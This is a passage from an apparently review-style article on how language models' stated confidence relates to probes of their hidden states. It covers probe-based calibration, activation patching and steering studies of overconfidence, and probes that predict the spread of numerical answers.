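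Another experiment suggests that the forecaster's stated probability and the probe's estimate have a common source. The researchers made 1,792 comparisons by removing real articles from prompts or adding a fake one. The probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability 84% of the time. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than five points while the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe's estimate still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79% of those cases. So the stated probability depends at least partly on the evidence, even though the forecaster's high probabilities are too high.

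### Detecting an error without predicting the result

A probe's labels determine what it measures. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) trained probes to detect planted errors instead of right answers. They wrote arithmetic problems with two to four steps and, in some copies, replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, for example by adding two numbers instead of multiplying them. The model then had to continue from there. A logistic probe distinguished altered problems from unaltered ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models and settings. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training data.

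Yet the same probe couldn't predict which planted errors would make the final answer wrong. Its AUROC on this task was between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. All the altered problems contain an error, so a probe that detects errors gives nearly all of them a high score. Whether the model recovers may depend on whether it recalculates the earlier step or copies it, and the training labels didn't record that.

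Goel and colleagues had also expected an error signal lasting several steps to predict failure better than a single high peak, but neither measure predicted it. When they had the model redo the altered step, the probe flagged an error in 32–39% of cases, down from 96–100%, but nearly as many answers went from right to wrong as from wrong to right. They therefore claim only that the hidden states contain information about the error, not that the model uses it.

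The models' stated confidence did not show which answers were right either. It took only two values, and answers with the higher value were wrong about as often as answers with the lower one.

The test of failure prediction has its own weaknesses. In all but the one setting that used thinking mode, the models solved only 23–31% of the unaltered problems, so in most cases the planted error couldn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. The printed formula also counts a problem as "no failure" if the model gets it wrong both with and without the planted error, so even a perfect predictor of wrong final answers would get a mediocre score. The result is a good reason not to treat an error detector as a confidence estimate, but it isn't evidence against correctness probes, whose labels come from the final answer.

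### Teaching a model to state the probe's estimate

If a probe's estimate is better than the stated one, a developer could train the model to state the probe's number. Users would then get it as ordinary text, without access to hidden states. Xi and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model:

1. They trained a probe on 10,000 trivia questions, using the hidden state just before the final answer.
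2. They sampled 20 responses to each training question and scored every response with the probe.
3. They replaced the confidence in each response with the probe's score. For example, the model had named York as the first British European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. (It was Glasgow.) The probe gave 66.5%, so the edited response says 66.
4. A second model rejected responses whose wording no longer fitted the new number.
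5. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the remaining responses.

They also trained models on other confidence labels, and tested everything on TriviaQA and on three sets of factual questions that played no part in training:

| Confidence from Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three sets | AUROC, other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
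| Stated, then relabelled using TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| After training on the share of samples that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| After training on sampling agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| After training on each response's probe score | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| After training on the question's average probe score | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| After ConfTuner training | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
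| The probe itself | 0.015 | 0.056 | – |

Training on the same responses without changing the numbers left ECE on the other three sets at 0.522, so nearly all of the difference in ECE came from changing the numbers.

The probe's scores were better labels than the share of samples that were right, even though that share more accurately estimates how often the model answers a question correctly. Xi and colleagues tried mixing the two. Labels with the probe's ranking of the responses and the other method's values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other three sets. Labels with the other method's ranking and the probe's values gave 0.233, so the ranking mattered more than the values. Their explanation is that a probe's score depends only on the hidden state, so a model can learn to reproduce it. The share of right samples also reflects things that the hidden state doesn't contain, which the model can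 only memorize question by question.

A probe may not be necessary, though. ConfTuner, an earlier method, trains the stated confidence directly on whether answers were right, with a penalty based on the Brier score. It came close to the probe-trained models on ECE and had a better AUROC. Its main drawback was inconsistency within responses. When a response also stated a confidence during the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the model trained on each response's probe score.

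*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports a less encouraging result for a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, with the plan and criteria for success set before testing. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and each question's confidence label ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. The paper calls this self-consistency, but the label measures correctness rather than agreement, so ten identical wrong answers would get 5%. After training on these labels, the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.55 to 0.51, and its accuracy fell from 57% to 50%.

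The cause was a planned filter that kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. This removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to output 95% every time. An unplanned second attempt without the filter raised AUROC to 0.77. But the model's stated confidence was now almost always either 5% or 95%, and answers given those confidences were right 22% and 77% of the time, which works out to an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy again fell to 50%.

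The failure of the original plan therefore shows that small models need examples of reporting their uncertainty, not that they can't learn to do it. The best probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.84 before any training, so even in the second attempt the model didn't report all the information available.

Rewarding models for accurate stated confidence may leave a similar gap. *When Words Fall Short* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared confidence stated after such training with an estimator that uses hidden states. The estimator's AUROC was 0.16 higher on familiar questions and 0.08 higher on unfamiliar ones. Earlier studies had favoured stated confidence, which Xu and colleagues attribute partly to training the estimators for too long. When they trained their own estimator for longer, its Brier score on unfamiliar questions worsened from 0.184 to 0.258. But they fine-tuned a whole language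 model as the estimator, so its advantage can't all come from information already in the original model's hidden states.

### How much of the calibration comes from the labels

A correctness probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while a model stating its confidence gets no such help, so comparing the two directly is a bit unfair. Xi and colleagues used known answers to adjust the stated confidence. On TriviaQA, this lowered its ECE to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's 0.015. On the other three datasets, the adjusted confidence had an ECE of 0.274, while the probe averaged 0.056. The labels alone can explain the probe's good calibration on familiar questions, but not its advantage on unfamiliar ones.

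That advantage has limits. Hager and colleagues trained probes on easy science and common-sense questions, which the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, then tested the probes on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Llama 3.1 8B got only 25% of these right, and the question-only probe had an ECE of 0.73. If nearly all of that was overconfidence, the probe's average estimate was about 97%. Its training data included very few wrong answers, so it had little chance to learn how hidden states reflect uncertainty.

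To fix this, they randomly switched off parts of the model so that it failed more often on the same easy questions. They then trained a new probe on the weakened model's hidden states and applied it to the intact model. ECE on GPQA fell to 0.28, but across all their tests on hard questions, this method lowered AUROC as often as it raised it. The extra wrong answers mainly made the probe give lower numbers and did little to help it identify wrong answers.

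A probe also can't be expected to catch an error whose hidden states resemble those of a correct answer. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don’t Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. They found that the hidden states for one kind of wrong answer largely overlap with those for correct answers. Xi and colleagues found something similar using multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave it an average confidence of 67%.

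*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers the related explanation that probes detect how concentrated a model's possible answers are. Concentrated answers are often right, so a probe for concentration would appear to detect correctness except when the model's answers concentrate on a wrong one. To separate concentration from correctness, the paper also trains probes on pairs of wrong answers that the model gives with different probabilities.

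Right-or-wrong labels have a further drawback for numerical estimates. If a river is 1,100 km long, guesses of 1,090 km and 5,000 km may both be labeled wrong. A probe can learn from such labels how likely a guess is to be right, but not how far off it might be, which determines how wide a range should be.

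## Where inside a model does stated overconfidence come from?

Probes alone can't show what produces a stated "95%", so researchers change the model's internal activations and check whether the stated confidence changes. Three studies from 2026 that did this suggest that a model forms a confidence signal soon after its answer, and that components in the middle and later layers turn the signal into a number. The signal seems to depend only loosely on the information that best predicts whether the answer is right.

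### Three ways to interfere with a model

Each layer of a language model has two kinds of component. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions in the text, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Every component adds its output to the hidden state, which later components read. Researchers interfere with this process in three main ways:

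- Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another. Suppose a model states 50% confidence on one prompt and 95% on another. If copying a hidden state from the first run into the second lowers the 95%, that state carries something that affects confidence.
- Ablation removes a component's contribution. The researcher overwrites its output with zeros or with its average over many prompts, which erases anything specific to the current prompt. If the stated confidence changes, the model was relying on that component.
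- Steering adds a direction to the hidden state. The researcher averages the hidden states from high-confidence runs, subtracts the average from low-confidence runs, and adds a multiple of the result:

```
v  = mean state (high confidence) − mean state (low confidence)
h' = h + α × v
```

If v captures confidence, a positive α raises the stated number and a negative α lowers it.

These methods can all mislead. Ablation may have no effect because another part of the model carries the same information. Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses that direction. A large intervention may also disrupt the model, so careful researchers repeat it somewhere it shouldn't matter, such as at a neighbouring token.

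### Confidence stored just after the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by looking back at the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer straight away, store the result and retrieve it later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They used trivia questions and worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

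The prompt shows the model the question, its earlier answer and a line break, followed by over a hundred tokens of instructions and a colon. The model then states its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The hidden state at each token depends only on the text up to that point, so the state at the line break can't reflect the later request for confidence.

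In the patching experiment, the researchers removed the information about the model's answer by overwriting the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. The model's stated confidence fell to the lowest phrase. They then restored the original hidden state at one token in one layer. Restoring the line break in layer 25 of 62 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it, but only in layers after about the 30th.

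The state at the line break carries information about confidence itself, not just an answer from which later layers could work out a confidence. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by moving the state between unrelated questions. Moving it from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and the reverse swap raised it. The effect was larger than for swaps between questions with similar confidence.

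They also traced the route by preventing some tokens from reading others. For this they used a much shorter prompt, which asks for a confidence from 0 to 9:

| What they blocked | Share of stated digits that changed |
|---|---|
| The final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| The final colon reading the token after the line break (control) | about 10% |
| The final colon reading the line break | about 21% |
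| The line break reading the answer | about 20% |

Blocking the line break from attending to the answer had the largest effect in layers 22 to 28, and blocking the colon from attending to the line break had the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. This order fits the idea that the model stores a confidence and retrieves it later. With the long prompt, blocking the colon from attending to the line break had no effect, probably because tokens in between carried the information.

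Kumaran and colleagues consider this the main route to stated confidence, but recovering 24% of the confidence doesn't rule out other important routes. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model, restoring the line break still recovered confidence, but ablating it had no effect. The model's written reasoning contained much of the same information.

It is also less certain that models evaluate their answers automatically in ordinary conversation. The prompt first tells the model that it will see a question and its earlier answer, which may be enough to start an evaluation.

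The stored signal contains more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and hidden states at the line break explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal as a richer evaluation of the answer, but Gemma's stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well than the average token log-probability did (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75). Gemma was fairly well calibrated (ECE of 0.12), so the study helps explain how stated confidence arises but not why it is often far too high.

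### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) investigated why a model's stated confidence can be wrong when its hidden states contain a better estimate. Miao and Ungar studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mostly in their base versions. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the question to predict the share of answers that were right. In Qwen, the probe's output correlated with the actual share at 0.80. They trained another probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only to rate its chances of solving the problem.

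The weights of a linear probe define a direction in the space of hidden states. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Qwen, the similarity between the accuracy and confidence probes was below 0.04 in every layer. If two probes' directions are perpendicular, moving a hidden state along the confidence direction doesn't change the accuracy probe's estimate.

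This is weak evidence on its own, because Qwen's hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular anyway. Two probes can also read the same information in different ways. Miao and Ungar therefore deleted whole groups of directions. After they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, a probe for stated confidence still explained 96–99% as much variance as before. After they removed the ten best directions for confidence, the figure for an accuracy probe was 72–96%. So the two kinds of information are largely separate, with some overlap.

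Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship reverses when the model has to solve the problem as well as rate its confidence. Here they compared differences between average hidden states instead of probe weights. The similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence and −0.63 when it did both, although these figures come from different layers. Their name for this, "reasoning contamination", is misleading because they took the hidden states at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Their printed prompt also asks for the confidence before the solution. The wording of the prompt is therefore a likelier cause than the reasoning.

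To build a steering direction, they gave the model the same question with up to eleven different instructions about confidence, then compared the hidden states behind high and low ratings. Adding or subtracting this direction changed the stated confidence a great deal. They then used it to make the stated confidence match the probe's estimate of accuracy:

1. The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and estimates the model's chance of answering correctly.
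2. On separate questions, the researchers measure the average stated confidence at each steering strength.
3. For each new question, they choose the strength that should produce the probe's estimate.
4. The model states its confidence 50 times with this steering, and they take the average.

| Base model, mathematics problems | Mean confidence, steered down (α = −0.75) | Unsteered | Steered up (α = 0.75) | ECE, unsteered | ECE, matched to the probe |
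|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 45.3% | 85.8% | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.1% | 64.7% | 99.0% | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.3% | 66.0% | 92.5% | 0.360 | 0.107 |

A direction built from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects, though only weakly in Qwen. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly found that directions from five datasets had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 within each model. The direction therefore seems to be general across subjects.

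However, the direction may partly reflect an instruction to be cautious as well as confidence, because one instruction described the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. Miao and Ungar argue that comparing answers to the same question removes the influence of wording. The comparison removes the influence of the question, but not that of the instructions, whose wording they varied.

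Miao and Ungar also don't report how well calibrated the probe's estimates were before steering. Those estimates may have been just as good as the steered confidence, in which case all the improvement came from the probe and its labels. The experiment shows that the direction can control the stated number, but it is weaker support for their conclusion that the model has the right knowledge and merely fails to report it. Their probe uses a state from before the answer, so it may mostly measure how hard the problem is.

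### Components behind confident wrong answers

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Tianyi Zhao and colleagues looked inside two small models, Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.2 3B, for the components that produce high confidence in wrong answers. Each model answers a factual question and then rates its confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers' confidence signal, measured at the last token before the rating, is the average raw score the model gives to the first tokens of high numbers, such as 80 and 90, minus the average for low numbers, such as 10 and 20.

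For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that replaced it with the true answer and changed nothing else. They kept the questions on which this swap sharply lowered the confidence signal, and traced which connections between components caused the difference. Qwen has about 528,000 such connections and Llama about 693,000. Cutting the 3,000 most influential removed 74% to 79% of the signal.

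Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers. In Qwen, they were mainly MLP blocks in layers 24 to 35 of 36. In Llama, the most important were MLP blocks and two attention heads between layers 13 and 27. Eight of Qwen's ten highest-ranked components on PopQA, a set of factual questions, also ranked in the top ten on two other datasets.

It may seem odd that inserting the true answer would lower confidence. Zhao and colleagues tested other replacements on Qwen. For example, the model had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden was an architect:

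| Replacement | Example | Average change in signal |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | politician | −8.50 |
| True answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

The signal fell by a similar amount whether the replacement was true, false or absurd. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the model's own answer and are largely insensitive to the truth. They suggest the components may impose a default bias towards high confidence.

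But a firmly held wrong belief would have the same effect. If a model's internal processing strongly favors "architect", "politician" should lower its confidence just as "priest" does. This explanation is more plausible because the question selection favored cases in which the model preferred its own answer to the true one. On questions where the true answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. The experiment therefore identifies components that support confidence in some wrong answers, but it doesn't show that they raise confidence regardless of what the model believes.

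### A near-perfect ECE from nearly constant confidence

Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the overconfidence by changing the ten highest-ranked components. For ablation, they replaced each component's output with its average from runs with the true answer inserted. For steering, they subtracted part of the average difference between the original and altered runs. They made these changes only while the model was rating its confidence, so its answers stayed the same.

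With ablation, Llama's ECE on PopQA fell from 0.570 to 0.018. This looks like an almost complete repair, but a constant confidence can have an excellent ECE too. If a model with accuracy a always states confidence c, its scores are:

```
ECE   = |c − a|
Brier = (c − a)² + a × (1 − a)
```

Subtracting the squared ECE from the Brier score therefore leaves a × (1 − a), which is 0.16 when the accuracy, a, is 20%. A model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can get a lower result.

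| Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA | ECE | Brier score | Brier score minus ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.170 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 | 0.151 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| Ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

Ablation and strong steering give almost exactly the result expected if Llama stated the same confidence for every answer and got 20% of them right. The original scores suggest that its accuracy was close to 20%. If the original confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, as Zhao and colleagues say, the 0.170 in the table implies an accuracy of at most about 22%.

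If accuracy was 20%, confidence after ablation contained essentially no information about which answers were right. If accuracy was 22%, some information remained, but only about a third as much as after steering at strength 0.5. The milder steering is probably the better fix. Its ECE is worse than ablation's, but its Brier score is better because it preserves more of the differences in confidence between answers. Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would help settle the question.

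A model that is right 20% of the time would get a Brier score of 0.16 by always stating 20% confidence, so the fall from 0.495 to 0.161 isn't evidence of useful confidence either.

Platt scaling, a simple way of relabelling stated confidence, also gave a better ECE than both repairs to the components in all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, reaching 0.008 for Llama on PopQA. It uses answers already marked right or wrong to fit a curve that converts stated confidence into a probability. But relabelling can have the same weakness. If the stated confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones, the fitted curve is nearly flat and gives almost every answer the overall success rate.

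### A repair that targets likely errors

A repair can avoid this problem by lowering confidence only on answers that are probably wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on mathematics problems in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. The model solves a problem, then writes "yes" or "no" to say whether it is confident. Before the model writes "yes" or "no", a probe estimates the chance that a "yes" would accompany a wrong answer. If the estimate is at least 50%, the method strengthens or weakens the outputs of selected attention heads in the next four layers, by amounts learned from graded answers.

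Qwen3-4B originally rated answers "yes" 97.5% of the time. The researchers measured its confidence as the probability of "yes" relative to "no". With the best-balanced version of the method, ECE fell from 0.219 to 0.092 and AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.911. The method changed 63.3% of the "yes" ratings on wrong answers to "no", but only 5.1% of those on right answers. Giving every answer the same confidence would produce an AUROC of 0.5, so that can't explain the rise in AUROC. On Gemma 3 4B, a version that acts just before the rating raised AUROC only from 0.768 to 0.817.

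Steering along one fixed direction had almost no effect on either model. The comparison may be unfair for Qwen, because the direction depended on wrong answers that Qwen had rated "no", and it rarely gave that rating. The probe probably supplied most of the new information about which answers were wrong, while the attention heads passed it on to the rating. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, also intervene on selected attention heads, but to correct the probabilities of multiple-choice options rather than stated confidence.

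### How the three accounts fit together

The three main studies agree that stated confidence has its own internal basis. In Gemma, token probabilities explained only a small part of stated confidence. Miao and Ungar found it largely separate from the information that predicts accuracy, and in Zhao and colleagues' test, confidence fell by about as much for true answers as for false ones. All three also found similar patterns across several datasets, so the mechanism doesn't seem to depend much on the subject of the question.

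Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as a sophisticated evaluation of the answer, while Zhao and colleagues suggest it reflects a default bias. Both could be right, since they studied different models and different points in the computation. A model could store a reasonable evaluation after its answer, and later components could then raise the stated confidence. Alternatively, the stored evaluation could already be too high, and later components could carry it through unchanged. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could measure the stored signal and the final components on the same overconfident answers.

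*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* also includes a steering experiment on Gemma 4 31B. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was independent of token probabilities changed whether the model committed to an answer or abstained. So at least in Gemma 4 31B, the signal affects the model's decision to answer as well as the words it uses to describe its confidence.

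All these experiments concern a model's stated chance of being right, not the width of a range, so the researchers could sort outputs by confidence and compare the hidden states behind them. When a model gives a 90% range, the user has set the confidence level, and only the width of the range reflects the model's uncertainty. A direction in the hidden states that changes "95%" to "60%" might not change that width.

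## Do hidden states hold the spread of a numerical answer?

Hidden states seem to hold the spread of a model's numerical answers, at least when the model continues a list of numbers. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes to predict how widely a model's answers would vary before it had written any digits. This appears to be the closest white-box research has come to studying overprecision. But they compared the predicted ranges with the model's own answers, and a range can match those closely and still miss the true value.

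### Why numbers are hard to probe

The prompt is only a list of numbers ending in a comma, such as "12.1, 13.4, 12.9,", and the model writes the next number. The probe reads the hidden state at the final comma from each of the last eight layers of Llama-2-7B, a total of 32,768 values. Llama 2 writes one digit per token, which makes the test harder because the first digit doesn't determine how large the number will be. The probe can succeed only if the hidden states at the comma already reflect the size of the next number.

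Training such a probe is also difficult when the numbers differ greatly in size. Ordinary regression minimizes the total squared error. Predicting 0.04 when the right value is 0.02 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 0.0004 to that total, while a 1% error on a right value of 5,000 adds 2,500. Training would therefore improve the predictions for large numbers and do little for small ones.

A common remedy is to predict logarithms, as *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) does for the numbers in addition problems. But negative numbers have no ordinary logarithm, and many of these series contain them. Piskorz and colleagues instead split each number into an order of magnitude and a scaled value:

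```
m = log10 |y|, rounded down      347 → 2
r = y / 10^m                     347 → 3.47
```

One part of the probe is a classifier that gives a probability to each possible order of magnitude m, and the other part predicts r for each m. On series with values between −1 and 1, where size matters least, the split probe predicted the median of the model's answers with a mean squared error of 0.0058, compared with 0.0100 for a plain neural network and 0.0101 for the same network with logarithms added. On series of mixed sizes, the classifier got the order of magnitude right more than 90% of the time.

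### Training on quantiles

To get a range, the probe has to predict quantiles. The 95% quantile is the value that 95% of the model's answers fall below. The researchers used seven levels: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%. The outermost pair encloses a 95% range, the next pair a 90% range and the inner pair a 50% range.

The training penalty for a quantile is the pinball loss. For a level τ, a predicted quantile q and one of the model's answers y:

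```
loss = τ × (y − q)           if y is above q
loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y)     if y is below q
```

Suppose the probe predicts 120 for the 95% quantile. An answer of 130 gives a loss of 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, while an answer of 110 gives a loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Raising the prediction slightly subtracts 0.95 per unit from the loss for each answer above it and adds 0.05 per unit for each answer below it. These changes cancel out when 19 answers lie below the prediction for each one above, so the loss is lowest at the true 95% quantile.

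The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of a range, multiplied by 2/α. For a 90% range from 80 to 120 and an answer of 130, the loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 at the lower end and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 at the upper end. Their sum is 12, and multiplying by 20 gives 240, the same score as the formula for ranges. So the probe learns to give ranges with good interval scores, but measured against the model's own answers instead of the truth.

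For training data, Piskorz and colleagues generated curves such as sine waves, added varying amounts of noise, and cut out excerpts of 3 to 40 numbers. They then sampled 100 continuations of each excerpt from Llama-2-7B.

### How well the ranges match the model's answers

On excerpts that the probe hadn't seen, its ranges contained almost exactly the intended share of the model's answers:

| Largest values in the series | Answers inside 90% ranges | Answers inside 95% ranges |
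|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| ±10 | 91.3% | 96.1% |
| ±1,000 | 90.7% | 95.7% |
| ±10,000 | 90.5% | 95.4% |

The 50% ranges contained between 48% and 53% of the answers. Llama-3-8B gave similar results, while the ranges for Phi-3.5-mini were slightly too narrow, with the 90% ranges containing 87% to 89% of the answers.

A probe can have good average coverage without identifying which series make the model uncertain, because ranges that are too wide for some series can offset ranges that are too narrow for others. The researchers therefore also compared the predicted and actual distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles for each series, and found a strong correlation. Part of the correlation may come from dividing both distances by the median, which can be close to zero.

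The ends of the ranges are much less accurate than the middle. On the series with values up to ±1, the probe missed the median of the model's answers by 0.05 on average, the 5% and 95% quantiles by 0.40, and the outermost quantiles by about 0.6. So a 95% range for a single series can be badly wrong even though the average coverage is right.

Some of that error comes from the measurement. Out of a hundred samples, typically only two or three fall beyond each end of a 95% range, and about 8% of the time none fall beyond a given end. The "actual" 97.5% quantile of one series is therefore itself a rough estimate. This affects training less, because the probe learns from the tails of thousands of series together.

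The sampling method also trimmed the tails of the distribution by keeping, at each step, only the most likely tokens that together made up at least 95% of the probability. If the model gives 96% to a first digit of 4 and 4% to a first digit of 9, no sample will start with 9. The samples are therefore likely to be less spread out than the model's full distribution, and a probe that matches them will be too narrow as well.

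### Weaker results on unfamiliar series

The artificial test was also easier than it looks. The researchers cut up to 120 excerpts from each curve and divided the excerpts at random, so most test excerpts probably overlapped with training excerpts. Their experiments on real series, such as births in the United States and numbers of air passengers, include stricter tests. They used about 45,000 excerpts from 31 collections and trained three versions of the probe:

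| Training data | Answers inside 90% ranges on real series |
|---|---|
| Other excerpts from the same collections | 88.5% |
| Different collections of real series | 82.1% |
| Artificial series only | 67.7% |

Coverage fell as the training data became less similar to the test data. Differences in the size of the numbers probably explain much of the last result. The values in the artificial series stopped at 10,000, so that probe had no category for larger orders of magnitude, but some of the model's answers on real series were around 10 trillion. Piskorz and colleagues also suspect that size was the main obstacle.

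A transferred probe can underestimate the spread of the model's answers. If the probe's ranges contain too few true values, the cause may be this error rather than overprecision in the model's answers.

### Covering the answers or covering the truth

All of these figures measure coverage of the model's own answers, whereas overprecision depends on coverage of the true value. The two match if the true value is distributed like another sample from the model, but they differ when the model's answers cluster more tightly than its knowledge justifies.

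Suppose a model's answers about the length of a river follow a bell curve centred on 1,100 km with a standard deviation of 50 km. Then 95% of its answers lie between about 1,002 and 1,198 km. A probe recovers exactly this range from the hidden state, and does equally well for a hundred other rivers. New samples from the model fall inside the ranges 95% of the time, so the probe is perfect by the measure in the tables above. But only 60 of the hundred true lengths lie inside, so the model is overprecise even though the probe recovers its spread correctly. If the model's errors also follow a bell curve, the ranges would have to be 2.3 times as wide to contain 95 of the true lengths, or about 872 to 1,328 km for the first river.

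With the same bell curves, other combinations give different results:

| Probe's 95% range | Spread of the model's answers | Coverage of answers | Coverage of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Right | 95% | 95% |
| Exact | Too narrow | 95% | 60% |
| Too narrow | Right | 60% | 60% |
| Too wide | Too narrow | Nearly 100% | 95% |

Coverage of truth alone can't distinguish the second row from the third, where the error comes from the probe. Good coverage of truth also doesn't prove that the model's own spread is right, because two errors cancel in the last row. Coverage of answers alone can't distinguish the first row from the second.

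Piskorz and colleagues report how often the probe's ranges contained the model's answers but not how often they contained the true values, so we don't know whether Llama-2-7B was overprecise on these series. They did use the true next values to test point forecasts, and the probe's were about as accurate as the average of the model's 100 samples (a mean squared error of 0.0562 against 0.0555). If Epstein and colleagues are right that a model's full distribution is reasonable and each reply uses only a slice of it, a faithful probe of the full distribution would cover the true values too. The river example assumes instead that the full distribution is itself too narrow.

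Other researchers apply the pinball loss to real outcomes instead of samples. *Toto 2.0* (2026) does this for a dedicated forecasting model, and *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) retrains the small language model Qwen3-0.6B in a similar way. *Text-to-Distribution Prediction with Quantile Tokens and Neighbor Context* (2026) extends the idea to text, predicting real-world distributions from data that include Airbnb listings. This training pushes ranges towards covering the truth, so it could reduce overprecision. It is less useful for diagnosing overprecision, because the new ranges no longer describe the answers the original model would have given.

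### From lists of numbers to factual questions

A model can estimate the spread of the next number in a series from the scatter of the numbers in the prompt. If consecutive numbers differ by about 10, the next one will probably differ by about 10 too. A question about the length of a river includes no such series, so the spread has to come from the model's own lack of knowledge. Soll and colleagues found that people capture natural scatter fairly well but leave out their own ignorance. If models are similar, a probe could do very well on number series and still find far too little spread on factual questions.

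The hidden state at the final comma carries information about the earlier numbers in the list, so the probe might calculate their scatter instead of reading a spread that the model has computed. A probe given only the raw list would be a good check. Piskorz and colleagues tried simple alternatives based on the raw numbers, such as the average of the series, for point forecasts but not for ranges.

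The same prompt can produce replies of very different lengths, and the prompt doesn't show how much they will vary. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Length Prediction*, predicted how many tokens a model would write in reply to mathematics, coding and other prompts. In six examples they show, the longest reply was two to four times the median length. They sampled several replies to each training prompt, then trained a small network to predict the whole distribution of lengths from the hidden state at the prompt's last token. For Qwen2.5 7B, the network's average error was 56.8 tokens, compared with 60.7 for a network trained only on the median length. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 44.3 and 45.8.

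Here the distinction between answers and truth does not apply, because the quantity being predicted is the model's own behaviour. But Wang and colleagues scored only the predicted median, not the coverage of any range. Their results show that information about the typical length exists before the reply starts, but only suggest that information about the spread does too.

### Does the model use the spread?

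Even a probe that predicts the spread perfectly may rely on information the model doesn't use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this problem in Llama-2-7B, using birth years. It swaps the part of the hidden state along a chosen direction between two prompts and tests whether the decade the model predicts changes accordingly. Directions found by probes trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights, tend to fail such tests. Piskorz and colleagues used a penalty of this kind but didn't intervene on the model.

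Two studies of simpler tasks did. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) found that linear probes could recover, almost perfectly, a sequence's length and running counts of what had appeared in it. Patching this information in Qwen2.5 7B changed the probabilities of the next token. Length matters for uncertainty because six heads in 10 coin tosses and 600 in 1,000 both suggest a 60% chance of heads, but the second estimate is ten times as precise. The model therefore holds the information needed to calculate how uncertain an estimate is, but the change in next-token probabilities doesn't show that it makes this calculation.

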